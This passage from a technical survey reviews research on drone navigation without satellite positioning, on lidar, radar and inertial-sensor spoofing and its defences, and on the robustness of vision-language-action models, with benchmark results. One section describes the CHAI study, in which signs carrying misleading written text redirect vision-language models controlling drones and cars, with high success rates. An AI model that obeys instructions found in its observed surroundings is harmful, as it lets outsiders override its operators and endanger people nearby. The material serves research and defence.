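A drone can estimate its position by comparing camera images of the ground with stored aerial images. Tomahawk cruise missiles used an early form of this in 1986. At 100 metres above the ground, each pixel of a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels covers 20 centimetres, so image resolution is rarely the main limit. Snow can hide the features the software needs, and fields or rooftops that look alike can lead it to match the wrong place.

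Terrain matching measures the height of the ground along the route with radar or lidar and looks for the same profile on an elevation map. It works through cloud if the altimeter uses radar. A single measurement gives a position error along the route of roughly the height error divided by the slope. A height error of 3 metres therefore produces a position error of 30 metres on a 10 per cent slope and 300 metres on a 1 per cent slope. Over completely flat ground, the measurements cannot determine the position, just as lidar cannot determine how far along a smooth corridor a robot is.

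Magnetic matching uses small local variations in the Earth's field, caused mainly by the rocks below. It works at night, in cloud and over water. The Earth's whole field is about 50,000 nanotesla. If it changes by 20 nanotesla per kilometre and the measurement is off by 2 nanotesla, the position error is about 100 metres. Currents in a drone's motors can easily cause measurement errors of this size unless the designers correct for them or mount the sensor away from the motors. According to the Belfer Center paper, no detailed global magnetic map is publicly available.

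Robots can also find their position using radio signals from mobile-phone masts, television transmitters or other satellites. These signals are often much stronger at the receiver than GNSS signals. A satellite 1,000 kilometres away would deliver about 440 times as much power as one 21,000 kilometres away if both sent equally strong signals towards the ground. In the earlier example, that would keep the signal usable despite the one-watt jammer, but a stronger or closer jammer could still drown it out. ASSURE, a US alliance of universities that studies drone safety, included navigation by mobile-phone signals in its flight and simulation tests of defences.

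Each method fails in different conditions, so the Belfer Center paper proposes using the most accurate one that works at the time. In a simulated 25-kilometre flight across Pratas Atoll in the South China Sea, under complete cloud cover, a drone tried to fix its position at 44 checkpoints. Camera matching supplied no fixes, terrain matching 31 and magnetic matching 10. At the other three checkpoints, the drone relied on inertial navigation. The median error was 21 metres.

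The 31 terrain fixes are hard to believe because an atoll is low and mostly water, and terrain matching performs poorly over such surfaces, according to the paper. The simulation gives each attempted terrain fix a success probability of about 0.78, so 44 attempts would produce about 34 fixes over any terrain. The run illustrates how a system could switch between methods, but it is not evidence that such a system would work over the atoll.

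### Humphreys's case for more resilient drones

Todd Humphreys, a professor who studies satellite navigation and its security, argued at the Munich Space Summit in 2026 that drones can be much more resilient to interference than they are now. According to RNT Foundation's *Unjammable Drones* (2026), this is possible if operators are willing to spend some money and effort, and his approach is layered so that the drone does not depend on any single source of position. Humphreys advises the foundation, which campaigns for more reliable navigation and timing.

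The layers have different weaknesses, which supports his argument. Jamming GNSS does not affect terrain matching, and cloud that blocks a camera's view of the ground does not affect an antenna array. But each layer adds cost, weight and power use, and a small drone can carry only some of the layers. An operator in a mountain valley might choose terrain matching, which would be almost useless for surveying flat farmland.

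The foundation asks whether each operator should pay for this equipment or a government should pay for stronger shared signals. It illustrates the choice with invented figures of $3,000 per drone and $100 million for national infrastructure, which would reduce the equipment cost to a few dollars per drone. On those numbers, infrastructure becomes cheaper at about 33,000 drones. The comparison leaves out maintenance. The two options also do not protect equally well, because a drone that relies on shared radio signals loses its position if someone jams those too.

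## Interference with lidar, radar, cameras and inertial sensors

An attacker can also send false signals to a robot's other sensors. Such a sensor-level attack falsifies the measurement before any perception software runs, so software that works as designed can still make a car brake for an obstacle that does not exist. Adversarial patches and signs are different, because the sensor records them correctly but a learned model misinterprets them.

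Many sensor-level attacks work in a laboratory, but whether they endanger a moving car or drone depends on the attack's range, the target's speed and sensors, and how its software handles the false data.

### Physical principles

A lidar reports a point wherever it receives an echo. If a false laser pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar reports a surface 15 metres away. False pulses can also overwrite real echoes and remove real objects from the point cloud. *PhantomLiDAR*, a 2025 paper, found that electromagnetic interference, which requires no laser, can also disturb a lidar by coupling into its receiving circuit, its monitoring sensors or the parts that steer its beam.

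Most automotive radars transmit a signal whose frequency rises steadily. They calculate distance from the difference in frequency between the echo and the signal they are sending at that moment. A transmitter that imitates the sweep with a delay creates a false echo, and plain noise can hide real ones. The attacker needs little power because the false signal travels only one way. At a distance $R$, the echo from an object with radar cross-section $\sigma$ is weaker than a direct signal from an equally powerful transmitter by a factor of

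$$\frac{\sigma}{4\pi R^2}.$$

For a car with a cross-section of 10 m² at 50 metres, this is about 1/3,000. Software can check whether the object's speed, measured from the frequency shift, matches the rate at which its distance changes. An attacker then has to falsify both consistently.

Bright light saturates a camera's pixels, and light scattered in the lens can wash out the rest of the image. Dazzling a camera this way is closer to jamming than to spoofing, because it mostly removes information. Electromagnetic interference can disturb the electrical signals inside the camera and add stripes or noise to an image of an ordinary scene.

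The accelerometers and gyroscopes in most robots contain tiny masses on springs. Sound near a spring's natural frequency shakes the mass, and the sensor registers this as motion. The vibration is much faster than any real movement of the robot, but sampling can make it look slow. At 1,000 readings per second, a vibration at 5,001 Hz gives the same readings as one at 1 Hz. A constant false acceleration of 0.1 m/s² would shift a dead-reckoned position by 5 metres after ten seconds.

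A drone may crash sooner than that, because it uses inertial data to stay level. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones, gives 400 times per second as an example of how often a drone's low-level controller runs. Soundproofing and electronic filtering before sampling reduce the vibration, but software that filters the readings afterwards cannot tell the false slow motion from real motion.

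### Lidar spoofing from the laboratory to the road

In the first lidar attacks, researchers replayed a sensor's own pulses to make objects appear nearer or farther than they were, according to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021). A simple replay arrives late, so it can't make a false object appear closer than the attacker. Later attacks overcame this by predicting when and in which direction the lidar would fire. One made Baidu's Apollo driving software detect a false obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead.

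These attacks initially injected few false points. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports at most 200 stable false points on one older lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16. *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a later attack, PLA-LiDAR, that could inject thousands. *WIP* (2023), a work-in-progress paper on removal attacks, criticises earlier research for testing only the VLP-16 and ignoring the defences in newer lidars.

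The most important of these defences is timing randomisation. A lidar that varies its firing time unpredictably by up to a microsecond shifts each false point by up to 150 metres, so the points no longer form the shape of a car. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* that this defeats attacks that rely on synchronisation. Randomisation does not stop removal attacks that flood the sensor with rapid pulses, because these do not need exact timing.

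Some newer lidars also use pulse fingerprinting, in which the sensor accepts only echoes that carry its own pattern. Manufacturers do not publish the details, but researchers think the pattern is the interval between two pulses. Rapid false pulses can match it by chance. A more complex pattern would be harder to match, but the extra pulses would use more laser power, which could endanger eyes or reduce the lidar's range.

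The other weak assumption in earlier work was that the target stood still or moved slowly. In the eight earlier physical studies that Sato and colleagues list, the attacker was at most 15 metres away, and no target approached at more than 5 km/h. Distance makes aiming difficult because, at 100 metres, an error of one degree moves the beam 1.7 metres, far enough to miss the sensor.

Sato and colleagues built an automatic aiming system and tested it on vehicles driving at up to 60 km/h, starting from 110 metres away. Their removal attack succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres away. A second version, designed to defeat pulse fingerprinting, succeeded every time down to a distance of 40 metres. The team also injected more than 1,000 false points at 60 km/h, but that attack depends on predictable scan timing, so it mainly threatens older lidars.

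A car at 60 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 28 metres to stop. It would hit an object that became visible at 20 metres but could stop for one that became visible at 40.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle failed to detect an object the size of an SUV and hit a mock car. According to the project's website, this removal test took place at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road. The attack therefore reached a fast vehicle's sensor in the high-speed tests, but was shown to cause a collision only at low speed. The roadside set-up also assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height.

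Lidar spoofing can also change a robot's estimate of its own position. In the corridor used earlier to explain degeneracy, only 40 points on the end wall determined the robot's forward position. If an attacker adds 60 points that look like the end wall but are one metre closer, least squares shifts the estimate by 60 cm. With 1,000 genuine points on surfaces facing the robot, the shift is only 6 cm.

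*SLAMSpoof* (2025) scores how vulnerable scan matching is to spoofing, and reports the first real-world spoofing of a lidar robot's position during long-distance travel. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) varies the shape and timing of false lidar points, which raised success rates in cities and indoor spaces where earlier attacks often failed.

### Nine detectors in ATLAS

Most of the detectors in early spoofing studies are now old. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested a more varied set of nine. They simulated the attacks by altering validation data from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of driving recordings, and produced more than 460,000 point clouds from 195 drives of about 20 seconds each.

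For injection, the team copied lidar points from real cars into other scenes and removed any that a nearer object would hide. The false cars had between 100 and 1,000 points, which published attack hardware can produce. Some kept a fixed distance from the moving car, and others stayed in one place like parked cars. For removal, the team deleted 90 to 100 per cent of the points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide, using removal rates that Sato and colleagues had measured. Each attack window lasted about 3.2 seconds.

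The table gives results for seven of the nine detectors. The injection figures are for stationary false cars with 500 to 1,000 points, and the removal figures are for a 60-degree sector.

| Detector | Input | Score on clean data | False cars detected | Real cars missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 scan | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet | 1 scan and camera | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
| DSVT | 1 scan | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
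| CenterPoint-4f | 4 scans | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF-4f | 4 scans | 74.7 | 46% | 53% |
| MSF-8f | 8 scans | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 scans | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Zhang, Panse and colleagues conclude that detectors with higher scores on unattacked data are better at resisting attacks that hide real objects but more vulnerable to attacks that inject false ones. The number of scans a detector combines seems to explain the injection results better than its score on unattacked data. DSVT scores much higher than CenterPoint-4f on unattacked data but accepts fewer false cars. Combining four scans instead of one raised the rate at which CenterPoint accepted false cars from 32 to 45 per cent.

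The team attributes this to a common training method that pastes objects from one scene into another. A detector trained this way may learn to accept cars that appear without the usual shadows and obstructions. To investigate, the team gave a single-scan detector a memory of which areas were occupied. Removal attacks then succeeded slightly less often, and most injection attacks succeeded slightly more often. This evidence is indirect, and training the same detector with and without the pasted objects would be a better test.

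Even detectors that combined several scans relied mainly on the latest one. When an attack removed data from a 40-degree sector, CenterPoint-4f missed about 47 per cent of targets after one attacked scan and 90 per cent after four. When the next scan was clean, the miss rate fell to about 15 per cent, although three of the four scans in memory were still corrupted.

The results also depend on how *ATLAS* counts successes. A detection counts only if the volume shared by its box and the target's box is at least 70 per cent of their combined volume. A correctly sized box for a 4.5-metre car falls below this limit if it is 80 cm too far forward. The car is then counted as missed, though a planner would probably still brake for it. Likewise, a misplaced false car does not count as a successful injection but could still cause braking.

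The removal figures also include only scans in which the simulated attack fired, so an attacker's overall success rate would be lower. The rankings have not yet been checked with physical spoofing hardware. Timing randomisation would prevent the synchronised injection that the benchmark simulates.

### Mirrors and MirrorGuard

Neither timing randomisation nor fingerprinting detects a mirror, because the sensor receives its own pulse. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Seeing is Deceiving* with a 128-beam lidar on a car moving at up to 8 km/h in a closed parking lot in clear weather.

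In one test with a stationary car, a mirror placed in front of a 50-centimetre traffic cone four metres away made the cone vanish from the point cloud at every angle tried. The software marked the area as free space. An opaque board would also hide the cone, but the board itself would appear as an obstacle.

In another test, roadside mirrors reflected the laser pulses to create a phantom obstacle. With 0.18 m² of mirror, the smallest area tested, Autoware's detector classified the phantom as an unknown object. It classified it as a car with 65 per cent confidence at 0.36 m² and 74 per cent at 0.6 m². When Autoware was driving, the car stopped in every attack that Yahia and colleagues counted as successful, but they do not report how many attempts failed.

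MirrorGuard, Bouferroum and colleagues' defence, looks for three effects of a reflection. The line from the sensor to a phantom point must pass through the mirror. Because the mirror is opaque, the sensor cannot directly see anything behind it. The phantom is also unusually dark, because the pulse loses light at the mirror on the way out and again on the way back. If a mirror reflects 40 per cent of the light each time, only 16 per cent remains.

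The software first finds flat surfaces that could be mirrors, then checks whether the points behind them persist over several scans and are dark enough. It removes the confirmed phantom points before any object detector receives the data. On nine recordings from the mirror experiments, it removed 96.3 per cent of the phantom's points. Of all the points it removed, 98.3 per cent were reflections. It wrongly removed 483 of 22.9 million other points.

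Bouferroum and colleagues also ran Autoware in a driving simulator. The car stopped for the phantom in all 20 attack drives without the MirrorGuard defence, and in none with it. In another five attack drives with a second car following, the second car hit the first every time without the defence and never with it.

There is much less evidence on false alarms in ordinary traffic. The two public city recordings contain 459 scans, less than a minute of driving at ten scans per second. MirrorGuard removed no object-height points from the car's path in these recordings, but the team has not tested it specifically on glass buildings or wet roads, which also reflect laser pulses.

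MirrorGuard also delays suspicious points while it checks them. They reach the driving software 0.73 seconds after the scan, so if they belong to a real pedestrian, a car at 20 km/h has about four metres less in which to stop. The method needs at least four scans, so in simulated drives at 35 km/h it missed some phantoms that appeared in only three. It does not address mirrors that hide objects.

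### From a sensor error to a driving error

Zhang, Luo and colleagues examined 121 papers and traced how a false measurement could pass through perception, tracking, prediction and planning to cause a collision or an unnecessary stop. They give the conditions for each step but don't report how often a sensor error leads to a driving error.

The main example is a false car that makes an automated vehicle brake. A stationary false car must appear very close to trigger hard braking, and modern lidars and robust detectors make it difficult to create one within five metres. A moving false car farther away may be more effective. If it persists over many scans, the tracking software assigns it a path, and the prediction software may extend that path into the automated vehicle's lane.

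Fooling a detector in several consecutive scans is harder than fooling it once. If a detector accepts a phantom object in half of the scans, and the scans are independent, the chance that it accepts the phantom in a given three consecutive scans is one in eight. Real scans are not independent, though, and tracking software can fill gaps between detections. In removal attacks, which hide real objects, lapses in the attack help the defender because one correct detection may be enough to start braking.

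Detector results can also underestimate the danger. In the mirror recordings, the CenterPoint detector labelled the phantom a car in only 13 of 216 scans, but Autoware's planner stops for any obstacle in its path, even one the detector does not recognise. In the recordings with the largest mirror, Bouferroum and colleagues found a risk of stopping in 41 of 85 scans without MirrorGuard and in one scan with it.

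*SoK* (2022), an earlier survey of attacks on robotic vehicles, notes that lasers and physical objects can produce the same false lidar points. An attack that works with one method may therefore work with another. The survey also lists possible attacks that still needed validation, such as using false lidar points to change an object's apparent path. The 2025 survey covers only software with separate perception and planning stages, so its analysis may not apply to vision-language-action models.

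### Defences against an informed attacker

Signal-level defences act before the sensor produces a point cloud. Timing randomisation works even when the attacker knows about it, as long as the timing stays unpredictable. Pulse fingerprinting is weaker because other pulses can match its simple patterns by chance. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) lists other early proposals, including narrower receiving angles and pulses sent in random directions, but notes that none met all the survey's criteria, such as detecting an attack quickly.

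A flooding attack leaves the point cloud almost random, so software can recover little from it. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) instead uses the full waveform of the returning light, which may still contain the real echo even if the lidar would have reported a false one. An attacker who saturates the receiver could erase that echo too.

Point-cloud defences check for physically impossible scenes. A real car blocks the view behind it, so a "car" with many points visible through it is suspicious. An attacker who knows this can try to inject enough points to imitate a solid object. Bouferroum and colleagues report that these checks work poorly against phantoms created with mirrors. CARLO, which tests whether an object blocks the view behind it, missed all 191 phantoms in the recordings. Shadow-Catcher, which checks for the empty region behind an object,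 could not distinguish them from real vehicles.

An attacker who knows MirrorGuard's design can make the phantom brighter. In tests, doubling the brightness reduced the share of phantom points that MirrorGuard removed to 89.3 per cent on the real recordings and 81.6 per cent in simulation, but the simulated car still did not stop in any of ten drives. In a separate simulation with a pedestrian beside the phantom, MirrorGuard removed up to 7.2 per cent of the pedestrian's points. An attacker could therefore use the defence to weaken the evidence that a real person is there, though most of the points remain.

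Time-consistency defences check whether objects appear and move plausibly from scan to scan. One of them, ADoPT, also missed all 191 mirror phantoms, probably because a reflection changes smoothly as the car moves. For localisation, Nagata and colleagues compare the lidar position with inertial dead reckoning, and report that this accurately detects spoofing and reduces the resulting position error. As with GNSS, an attacker who knows about the check could try to shift the position slowly enough to stay within the expected inertial drift. An attacker who can also disturb the inertial sensor could try to make both estimates wrong in the same direction.

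## Corrupted images, adversarial patterns and misleading text

A neural network can choose the wrong action even when the camera records the scene accurately. A dim corridor may mislead it by chance, while a sticker on a road sign or a written notice may be designed to mislead it. Accidental and deliberate causes need separate measures of robustness.

### Average case and worst case

Let $\ell(\delta)$ be a model's loss, such as its error in metres, under a disturbance $\delta$. The two measures are

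$$L_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}\,[\ell(\delta)], \qquad L_{\text{worst}} = \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell(\delta),$$

where $P$ describes how often each disturbance occurs and $\Delta$ is the set of disturbances that an attacker can produce.

Suppose two networks estimate the distance to a stop sign that carries one of 1,000 equally likely stickers. Network A is off by 1 cm for 999 of the stickers and by 10 metres for the last one. Network B is off by 50 cm for all of them. A has a much lower average error, about 2 cm, but its worst error is 20 times B's. A test with 100 random stickers would miss A's failure nine times out of ten, while an attacker who can try all 1,000 will find it.

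The large number of pixels in an image widens this gap. Suppose a very simple model adds up 10,000 pixel values. If noise moves each value up or down by one unit at random, most of the changes cancel and the total typically shifts by $\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 100. An attacker who chooses the direction for every pixel can shift it by 10,000. Real networks are more complex, but they can behave much like this sum when the changes are small.

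### Navigation with corrupted images and instructions

Most benchmarks for embodied AI measure average-case performance, as do the corruption tests for SLAM and object detection. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested seven navigation agents in simulated buildings. Three follow written route instructions and four search for a specified object. The benchmark has eight camera corruptions (including blur, low light and lost frames), four depth-sensor corruptions and five ways of altering the instruction.

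Mild camera corruptions such as defocus and lens flare reduced success by about 6 to 7 per cent on average. Low light with sensor noise reduced it by about 29 per cent for one agent and 31 per cent for another. When frames dropped out, success fell by 22 to 27 per cent for the three agents that use only a camera. Of the two agents that also measure depth, one lost 15 per cent and the other lost nothing.

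Navigation agents can also fail when their depth readings are corrupted. VLFM kept 94 per cent of its normal success rate under camera corruption, the best result of the seven agents, but random noise in the depth readings cut its success rate from 50 per cent to zero. L3MVN fell from 50 to 2 per cent, while WMNav fell only from 55 to 49. Jiang and colleagues suggest that WMNav is less affected because it uses camera images to choose where to go and depth only to work out the geometry.

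Rewriting an instruction in a professional or formal style reduced success by 22 to 40 per cent, depending on the agent, and a friendly or novice style reduced it by 13 to 33 per cent. Capital letters made almost no difference. Changing the language could reduce success even more. Uni-NaVid, trained mostly on English, reached the goal in 59 per cent of runs with American English instructions and 12 per cent with Hindi ones. ETPNav, trained on several languages, did about equally well in all of them.

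The team compared three remedies for corrupted images on ETPNav. Data augmentation mixes corrupted images into the training data. Distillation trains a new network to imitate one that has already learned from corrupted data. Adapters are small extra layers, trained while the rest of the network stays fixed. The table shows how much of its normal success rate ETPNav kept.

| Remedy | Camera corruption | Depth corruption |
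|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, new corruption each frame | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Augmentation, one corruption per run | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Same, with stronger corruption | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 |

The figure for depth was 0.62 without any remedy. Adapters gave the best result for depth but did very poorly for the camera, which the team attributes to a mismatch with the image encoder. Distillation is the safest choice of the five because it did well for both depth and camera. But as with the object detector RoboDistill, the training used the same kinds of corruption as the test, so the scores may not hold for unfamiliar kinds.

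The fourth remedy is a language model that rewrites the instruction before the agent receives it. A small model fine-tuned to do this raised the share of success kept by 0.14 to 0.32. OpenAI's larger o3 model, given only a prompt, raised it by 0.03 to 0.20. On a real robot in a laboratory, ETPNav failed with a professionally worded instruction but reached the goal in 49 steps after the rewrite. The team reports step counts for these trials rather than success rates over many runs, so the trials illustrate the method more than they measure its effect.

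### Tests of vision-language-action models

The main robustness tests of VLA models concern manipulation, in which a robot arm handles objects. Several build on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes seven conditions, including the camera position, the lighting, the wording of the instructions and the arm's starting pose. OpenVLA, an early open model, succeeded in 15.6 per cent of the altered tasks and in under 1 per cent of those with a changed camera position. OpenVLA-OFT, a version with improved fine-tuning, succeeded in 69.6 per cent overall. Its success rate was 93.3 per cent with new backgrounds but only 31.9 per cent when the arm started in a different pose.

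Scores have risen since then. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent for its own model, 2.1 points above π0.5, a widely used VLA model. According to the paper, its method does not solve the problem of viewpoint changes or large rearrangements of the scene.

A high score on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 disturbances to LIBERO tasks at three levels of severity. They affected images, instructions, the arm's readings of its own position, its commands and the objects around it. Seven models succeeded in 79 to 97 per cent of the undisturbed tasks and 40 to 63 per cent of the disturbed ones. π0.5 scored 62.7 per cent on *LIBERO-MOR*, more than 20 points below its score on *LIBERO-Plus*.

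The averages also hide near-total failures. As motion blur increased from mild to strong, π0.5 fell from 67 per cent of its normal success rate to 0.5 per cent, while another model stayed near 68 per cent. Adding irrelevant content to the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT to 0.4 per cent of its normal success rate, though it performed fairly well under the other language changes. Five of the seven models kept 60 to 73 per cent of their normal success rate at the mildest level of the same disturbance.

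These percentages can't be applied directly to navigation. The arm stands in one place, usually with a fixed outside camera, and a task lasts a few hundred steps at most. A mobile robot's viewpoint changes constantly, so a navigation model is trained on many more viewpoints but also has to handle more blur. The robot's mistakes can also add up, because a wrong turn changes everything the camera sees afterwards. The manipulation tests are better evidence about which faults to look for, such as sudden collapse at a certain level of blur, than about how often a drone would crash.

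### Restoring images, retraining and adapting

One remedy repairs the image before the VLA model receives it. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to do this on pairs of clean and corrupted images. When black lines covered half the image, π0.5's success rate fell from 90 to 2 per cent, and restoration raised it to 87 per cent. With random pixel noise, however, restoration lowered the success rate from 87 to 79 per cent. It also lowered the success rate of a smaller model, SmolVLA, on clean images from 43 to 33 per cent.

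The network also raised π0.5's success from 65 to 89 per cent when a black square hid the centre of the image. It can't recover hidden pixels from the image itself, so it presumably filled them in from training images of the same ten tasks. In an unmapped building, a network like this might show clear floor where there is an obstacle it had never seen.

*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead retrains the model in two stages, first on increasingly corrupted instructions and images, then on clean data to regain its precision. Joint training, the usual alternative, mixes clean and corrupted data in one stage. The table gives OpenVLA's success rates in per cent. Disturbances are "familiar" if they appeared in training and "new" otherwise.

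| Training | Familiar text | New text | Familiar image | New image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.1 | 44.9 | 47.0 | 68.6 |
| Joint | 65.6 | 52.7 | 51.1 | 67.4 |
| Two-stage | 68.1 | 55.8 | 51.3 | 68.6 |

Nearly all the benefit of the two-stage method is in handling text. For images, it is hardly better than joint training, and for new image disturbances it matches the original model. The strength of a disturbance matters as well as its type. In a separate comparison with intense image noise, the two-stage model succeeded in 1 per cent of tasks, against 60.9 per cent for RobustVLA, a method that trains with stronger noise.

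*StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a model more robust to corrupted images without training on them. It replaces the layers that pass image features to the language model with a module that suppresses features unrelated to the rest. At the strongest corruption level, success on one group of LIBERO tasks rose from 58.5 to 82.0 per cent. On the longest tasks it rose from 26.2 to 45.3 per cent, so the model still failed more than half the time.

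The model can also adapt while it is working. Many VLA models plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) use the unexecuted part of each plan to adapt the model. If the image suddenly blurs, the software adjusts the model until its new plan agrees better with the rest of the old one, which the model made from a clear image.

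The method raised average success under five types of blur and fog from 43.9 to 53.2 per cent for SmolVLA and from 58.7 to 66.0 per cent for another model. On a real arm, a score for partial progress rose from 0.49 to 0.61. If the image is corrupted from the start, the method has no good plan to copy and gives almost no gain. On a mobile robot, it could also keep the model following an outdated plan, because a person stepping into the corridor changes the image just as corruption does.

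Since restoration helps with black lines but does harm with noise, a robot would benefit from knowing which disturbance currently matters. In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate how much removing one disturbance would reduce the risk of failure. When several disturbances occurred together, its average error for OpenVLA was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while general-purpose vision-language models had average errors of 0.24 to 0.31. The method covers only the types of disturbance in its training data.

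### Adversarial patches and signs

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a network misclassify or miss an object. The attacker chooses the pattern $p$ but not the exact distance, angle and lighting, which together form the view $v$. A physical attack therefore aims for

$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{v}\,[\ell(p, v)],$$

a worst case over patterns and an average over views. Researchers usually optimise the pattern on a network they can inspect and hope that it also works on the target. Such transfer is possible because networks trained for the same task often make similar mistakes.

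A hiding attack makes sign-recognition software miss a real road sign, and an appearing attack makes it detect one that isn't there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The two later studies that tested commercial vehicles each used only one vehicle model.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested hiding attacks on four vehicle models from major brands. They estimated that the results apply to at least a third of the commercial systems sold in the United States in 2023. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of vehicle, sign, attack and source network they tried. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. But the attacks succeeded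 every time against one vehicle function.

Wang and colleagues suspect that a memory in the commercial systems explains much of the difference. Once the software detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car passes it. Suppose the software has 20 chances to detect a sign as the car approaches, and a patch has a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign each time. If the chances are independent, the probability that the patch hides the sign every time is $0.9^{20}$, or 12 per cent. The true figure would be higher because successive images are similar. When the team accounted for this memory, some attacks with published success rates of about 50 to 90 per cent dropped to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full access to the network.

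The same memory makes appearing attacks easier. If a false sign fools the software only 10 per cent of the time, the probability of at least one false detection in 20 chances is 88 per cent, and the software then keeps the false sign in memory. The vehicle tests covered only hiding attacks, so their low success rate is weak evidence about false signs. That rate also does not apply to an attacker who can buy the target car and refine a pattern on it.

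### Text that acts as an instruction

A vision-language model can follow a written order that appears in an image, whereas a conventional sign detector can mistake one sign for another but can't follow instructions. The vision-language model converts the image and the operator's prompt into lists of numbers of the same form, which a language model processes together. Readable words in the image can therefore influence the output in much the same way as the prompt. Unless the designers add a safeguard, nothing reliably marks which words came from the operator.

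Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, studied misleading text on signs placed in a robot's view. The attacker can't touch the robot or break into its computer, but knows its general task and standing prompt, and can query the model beforehand. The team searched for wording and appearance that worked across many images of a scene, so that a sign would not depend on one exact view.

In simulation, the highest attack success rates were 95.5 per cent against a drone system that tracks objects, 81.8 per cent against a driving system and 72.8 per cent against a drone choosing where to land in an emergency. On a real robotic vehicle, the rate reached at least 87 per cent. The signs also worked in several languages. An attack counts as successful when the model gives the output the attacker wants, so the danger to people depends on how the rest of the robot's software uses that output.

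A sign's appearance matters as much as its wording. In one example, a driving system correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign with an instruction to proceed, but chose to drive on when the same word appeared in different colours. A few trials with plain signs could therefore mislead a developer into thinking the system is safe, just as tests with random stickers usually miss the one that defeats network A.

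### Training, guarantees and separate channels

Adversarial training prepares a network for chosen inputs by searching for a damaging one at each step of training. In place of the average loss over random corruption, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(x,\delta)\Big]$$

over the training images $x$. This works against attacks similar to those in $\Delta$, at the cost of much more computing and often some accuracy on clean images. It gives no guarantee, because the search may miss the worst input and an attacker may use one outside $\Delta$.

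Xie and colleagues' results suggest that training can make a model less vulnerable to misleading words. When the instruction mentioned irrelevant objects, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose from 2 to 64 per cent after training, although no text of that type appeared in training. The result may not hold for signs like those in *CHAI*, because this text was in the typed instruction and nobody had optimised it against the retrained model.

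Certified smoothing does give a guarantee. The software adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class has a probability $p$ above one half, the answer can't change as long as the total change to the image stays below

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the total change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the limit is 0.58. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels that changes each value by 0.5 produces a total change of 25, more than 40 times the limit.

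Patches require a different version, which classifies copies that each show only a narrow strip of the image, then takes a vote. If an image is 224 pixels wide and the software classifies 224 overlapping strips, each 20 pixels wide, a patch 30 pixels wide touches at most 49 of them. Each of those strips can switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two, so the patch can't overturn a lead of more than 98 votes. At 5 milliseconds per strip, classifying them one after another takes 1.1 seconds, during which a drone at 4 m/s travels more than four metres. The guarantee means only that the patch can't change the answer, which may still be wrong, and it doesn't apply to a sign that fills much of the view.

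The most direct defence against misleading text is to keep the operator's instructions separate from words the robot observes. The software can label text from the camera as information about the scene and prevent it from changing the task. Rewriting the instruction, as in *NavTrust*, does not do this, because the rewriting model never receives the text in the scene. A label may not be enough, since words the language model has been told to ignore can still influence it. A stronger design limits the model to a short list of commands and has conventional software check each one. A sign could not then make a drone switch off its motors in flight, because that command would not be available.

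Robots can't ignore all written words, because a car has to obey stop signs and a delivery robot has to read room numbers. A false notice that a roof is safe to land on can change where a drone lands, even though it contains no command. A drone that also requires its own depth measurements to show a flat, clear surface will reject some false landing sites whatever the wording, but it won't reject a flat roof that belongs to the attacker.

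## Loss and jamming of communication

A robot's radio link can fail in four ways. The robot may have no link, as when the rescue drone turns a corner behind thick concrete. The link may be slow or intermittent, so messages arrive late or in bursts. Someone may jam the link. Or the link may work well but carry false data, such as another robot's report of an obstacle that does not exist.

The right response depends on the type of failure. A robot that has driven out of range can turn back, and a robot with a slow link can send less data. Neither response helps much against a jammer that also covers the route back. False data are the hardest problem to detect because the connection still works normally.

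### Radio signals underground and among buildings

In open space, each doubling of the distance weakens a radio signal by 6 dB. Rock, concrete and bends weaken it much faster. Saboia, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *ACHORD*, fitted a simple formula to experimental data for Team CoSTAR's underground robots:

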